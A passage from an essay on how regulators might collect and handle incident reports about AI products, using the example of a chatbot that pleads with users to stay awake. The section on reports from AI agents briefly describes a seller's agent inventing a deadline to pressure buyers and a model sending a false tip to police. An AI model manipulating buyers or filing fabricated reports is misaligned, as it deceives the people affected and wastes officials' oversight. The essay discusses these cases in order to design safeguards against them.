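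That rule will produce false alarms. Suppose the app has a million users, and about 200 of them would go to hospital with a mental health crisis in an ordinary month for reasons unrelated to it. The fault raises this to 220. But chance alone typically moves a monthly count of this size by about 14 in either direction, so even a perfect count would take months to reveal the increase. Reading the cases could reveal the fault sooner, if three patients who had never met described the chatbot begging them not to go to bed.

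Counts are still useful for common harms if the regulator knows how many people use the product. Gailmard and colleagues list the lack of such figures as a main limitation of incident reporting. Abraham and colleagues found, for example, that press reports of self-driving car incidents stayed flat from late 2020 to late 2024 while the cars drove many more miles. Incidents per mile therefore seem to have fallen, though the data are too sparse to be sure. Companies that file complaints returns should therefore also report how many people use each product and for how long.

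### Deadlines and definitions

Current laws give developers between one and 15 days to report their most serious incidents. Deadlines that depend on severity make better use of officials' time than a single deadline, which would require companies to report trivial incidents as quickly as serious ones. This holds as long as companies can't easily choose the category, since they could gain time by calling a serious harm minor. A single deadline would be simpler and would avoid that problem.

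For grave harm, Wei and Heim suggest a short first report soon after discovery, which the company can amend as it investigates. Mara's company might report only what happened, which version of the chatbot was involved, when the harm began and whether it was continuing. Some of these reports will be wrong, and an official may act on a mistake. But at 10,000 people a month, each week spent waiting for a complete report means about 2,300 more people harmed.

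The definition of a reportable harm matters at least as much as the deadline. When the rules on car defects were vague, manufacturers denied that the problems investigators raised were safety defects, and one manufacturer later recalled cars for those same problems. Some American data breach laws didn't require companies to report the theft of encrypted data, so companies stayed silent even when the thieves had also taken the key. Complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole.

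Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier AI rule in New York as a warning against letting companies decide whether a rule applies to them. Companies have less discretion when a definition rests on facts an outsider can check. For example, "A user needed hospital treatment, and someone has linked it to the product" is easier to apply than "the model materially increased a catastrophic risk". The drawback is that companies will report many hospital stays that their products didn't cause. They could say so in the report, and officials could compare their explanations.

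Bommasani et al. and Gailmard et al. would both start with a narrow list of reportable events, because officials who receive too many reports miss the important ones. But a narrow list can exclude most of the events that people would call serious, as California's does. Both papers would therefore let the agency widen the list without waiting for a new law. This is sensible, but it works only if the agency learns about harms outside the list, so it needs voluntary reports from the start.

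Someone also has to decide what counts as one incident, which Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem. If each of the 20 hospital cases counts separately, the company files 20 nearly identical reports, but if they count as one incident, it could report the first case and never mention the other 19. A reasonable compromise is to require one report per fault, with an update whenever the company learns of another grave case.

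### Records and legal risk

An investigator needs evidence as well as reports. Dixon and Frase suggest that AI systems could have an equivalent of a flight recorder that saves technical details automatically. For Mara's chatbot, those details might be the model version, the app's instructions to it and the conversation itself. Keeping all conversations would create a large store of intimate messages that hackers or the police could seek. Keeping them for a few months, and longer only after a complaint or a safety alert, would lower that risk, though some evidence would be lost.

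Companies may also keep fewer records if a court could use them. Individuals have similar worries. In one survey of healthcare workers, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report an incident if lawyers couldn't obtain the report, although survey answers are weak evidence of what people would do.

Protecting companies' reports in the same way would make it harder for Mara to sue. A narrower rule could stop a court from treating the report as an admission of fault but still allow the underlying logs and emails as evidence. That would remove one reason not to report, but a company with incriminating logs would still have a reason to hide the incident.

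Some individuals, such as the warehouse worker who complains about her employer's scheduling software, may speak only if nobody knows their names. But an official can't easily ask an anonymous person follow-up questions, and the company can't correct the record of someone it can't identify. The regulator could let people choose whether to give their names, and ask separately whether it may share them with the company. Mara, who wants the company to change her account, would agree to both. The worker could give her name to the regulator alone or use an anonymous inbox.

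### Overload and reports from machines

A system that makes reporting easy can receive more reports than its staff can read. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that administering and reviewing mandatory reports of cyberattacks will cost the US government billions of dollars over ten years, though they think the benefits are probably much larger. Wei and Heim suggest that national bodies concentrate on severe incidents and those with lessons for a whole industry, and leave minor ones to local or industry systems.

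Suppose 10,000 reports arrive in a week and 20 describe grave harm. A team that can read 200 a day would need 50 working days to read them all. If software first flagged 90% of the grave reports and 2% of the rest, the team could read the roughly 218 flagged reports in just over a day, but it would miss two grave ones. Reading a random 100 of the unflagged reports would have only about a 2% chance of finding at least one of those two.

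Random checks are therefore a poor way to catch rare harms. A factual question on the form, such as whether anyone needed medical treatment, would catch most of what the software misses. It also avoids asking people to rate how serious their own problem is. Some people will lie to jump the queue, so the answer should decide only who reads the report first.

Some incident reports will come from AI agents, which makes the pipeline harder to design. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) proposes tools that agents and others could use to collect information about incidents and file reports. The reason is that harm may happen where the developer can't see it. Suppose an agent booking travel for Lena meets a seller's agent that invents a deadline to hurry the purchase. Lena may never learn about it, but her agent has a record of the whole exchange and could report it within seconds. If a thousand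 buyers' agents reported the same seller in a day, an official would learn of a small but widespread harm that few people would complain about.

An agent can make a detailed and plausible report of something that never happened, as one of Anthropic's models did when it sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. A business could also send thousands of invented reports about a rival, or bury real reports about itself under false ones. An agent's developer may also control what the agent reports, so nobody should rely on an agent to inform on the company that built it.

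A few rules would reduce these risks:

- Each report from an agent names a person or organisation that answers for it.
- The agent marks the report as machine-made and attaches its record of the event.
- The system groups near-identical reports and counts them by the person or organisation behind them, so that a thousand reports from one business count once.

These rules shouldn't apply to people who use a chatbot to help them write, but officials can no longer treat a long, careful letter as a sign of a serious case. They need to look at dates, screenshots and whether the person can answer a follow-up question.

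The people sorting reports should group them by model as well as by company. An official could then see, for example, that five insurers had rented the same faulty model. The person reporting usually won't know which model was involved, so the company would have to name it when it answers the report.

### Who else hears about a report

A report often reaches an office that can't act on it. Gailmard and colleagues propose building AI reporting into existing systems, so that reports of a faulty AI feature in a medical device would go to the FDA and reports of one in an aircraft would go to the aviation authorities. This uses existing expertise, but it can split the evidence about a single model among several agencies. In American cybersecurity, 22 federal agencies have at least 45 reporting requirements between them, some of which duplicate each other. Dixon and Frase therefore want a common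 format, so that officials can combine the reports.

One complaint to the right office can help many people. Meyer describes a Maryland couple who chose an insurance plan because it covered fertility treatment, then learned that it didn't cover the drugs the treatment needed. The state's insurance regulator can make the insurer provide the coverage it promised and correct the problem for its other customers, but the couple didn't know that the regulator took complaints. A chatbot user who complains to the wrong agency needs it to forward the complaint, because she may not try another agency.

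Other companies may need to know as well. The American cybersecurity agency has run a pilot that warned more than 7,600 organisations about weaknesses in their systems. Gailmard and colleagues report that these warnings led organisations to fix more than three million weaknesses. An AI authority could do the same for developers whose models share a flaw. But details that help a company fix a flaw can also help an attacker use it, so the warning should go to those who can fix it before the details are made public.

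Publishing something is still important, since outsiders can't otherwise tell whether anyone reads the reports. In their assessment of countries, Qiao and colleagues ask whether governments have published records of receiving or handling specific incidents, and whether they have formal arrangements for passing reports between institutions or telling the public. A country could meet both tests and still ignore most of the reports it received.

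In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025) propose making pooled reports from the public a regular way of evaluating AI systems. They argue that individual reports reveal problems nobody had thought to test for, and that pooling them shows which problems need action. Because this is a position paper, it is better support for running a trial than for predicting the result.

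### What the reporter hears back

An authority could treat reports as tips and never reply, which lets it accept any number of them. At the other extreme, it could investigate every report and explain its decision to the person who filed it. If that took two hours per report, 10,000 reports would take 20,000 hours, or roughly twelve people working for a year.

Most reporters could get something useful for much less. An automatic reply could give Mara a reference number and tell her which office has her report, where to seek a refund and whom to contact if she is in danger. When officials group her report with others or act against the company, the system could send everyone in the group the same message. Limited evidence suggests that replies encourage people to keep reporting. Aviation's reporting system regularly sends out warnings based on the reports it receives and has lasted for half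 a century. Some railway companies left their industry's system because they thought it achieved nothing.

The message could also help people who haven't reported yet. If the authority announces that it is examining complaints about chatbots that plead with users to stay, other users may recognise their own trouble, as Mara did when she read a stranger's post. But an early announcement can damage a company that turns out to have done nothing wrong, and can prompt people to report symptoms they would otherwise have blamed on exams. Officials could reduce both problems by describing the behaviour without naming the company, and by analysing reports from before and after the announcement separately.
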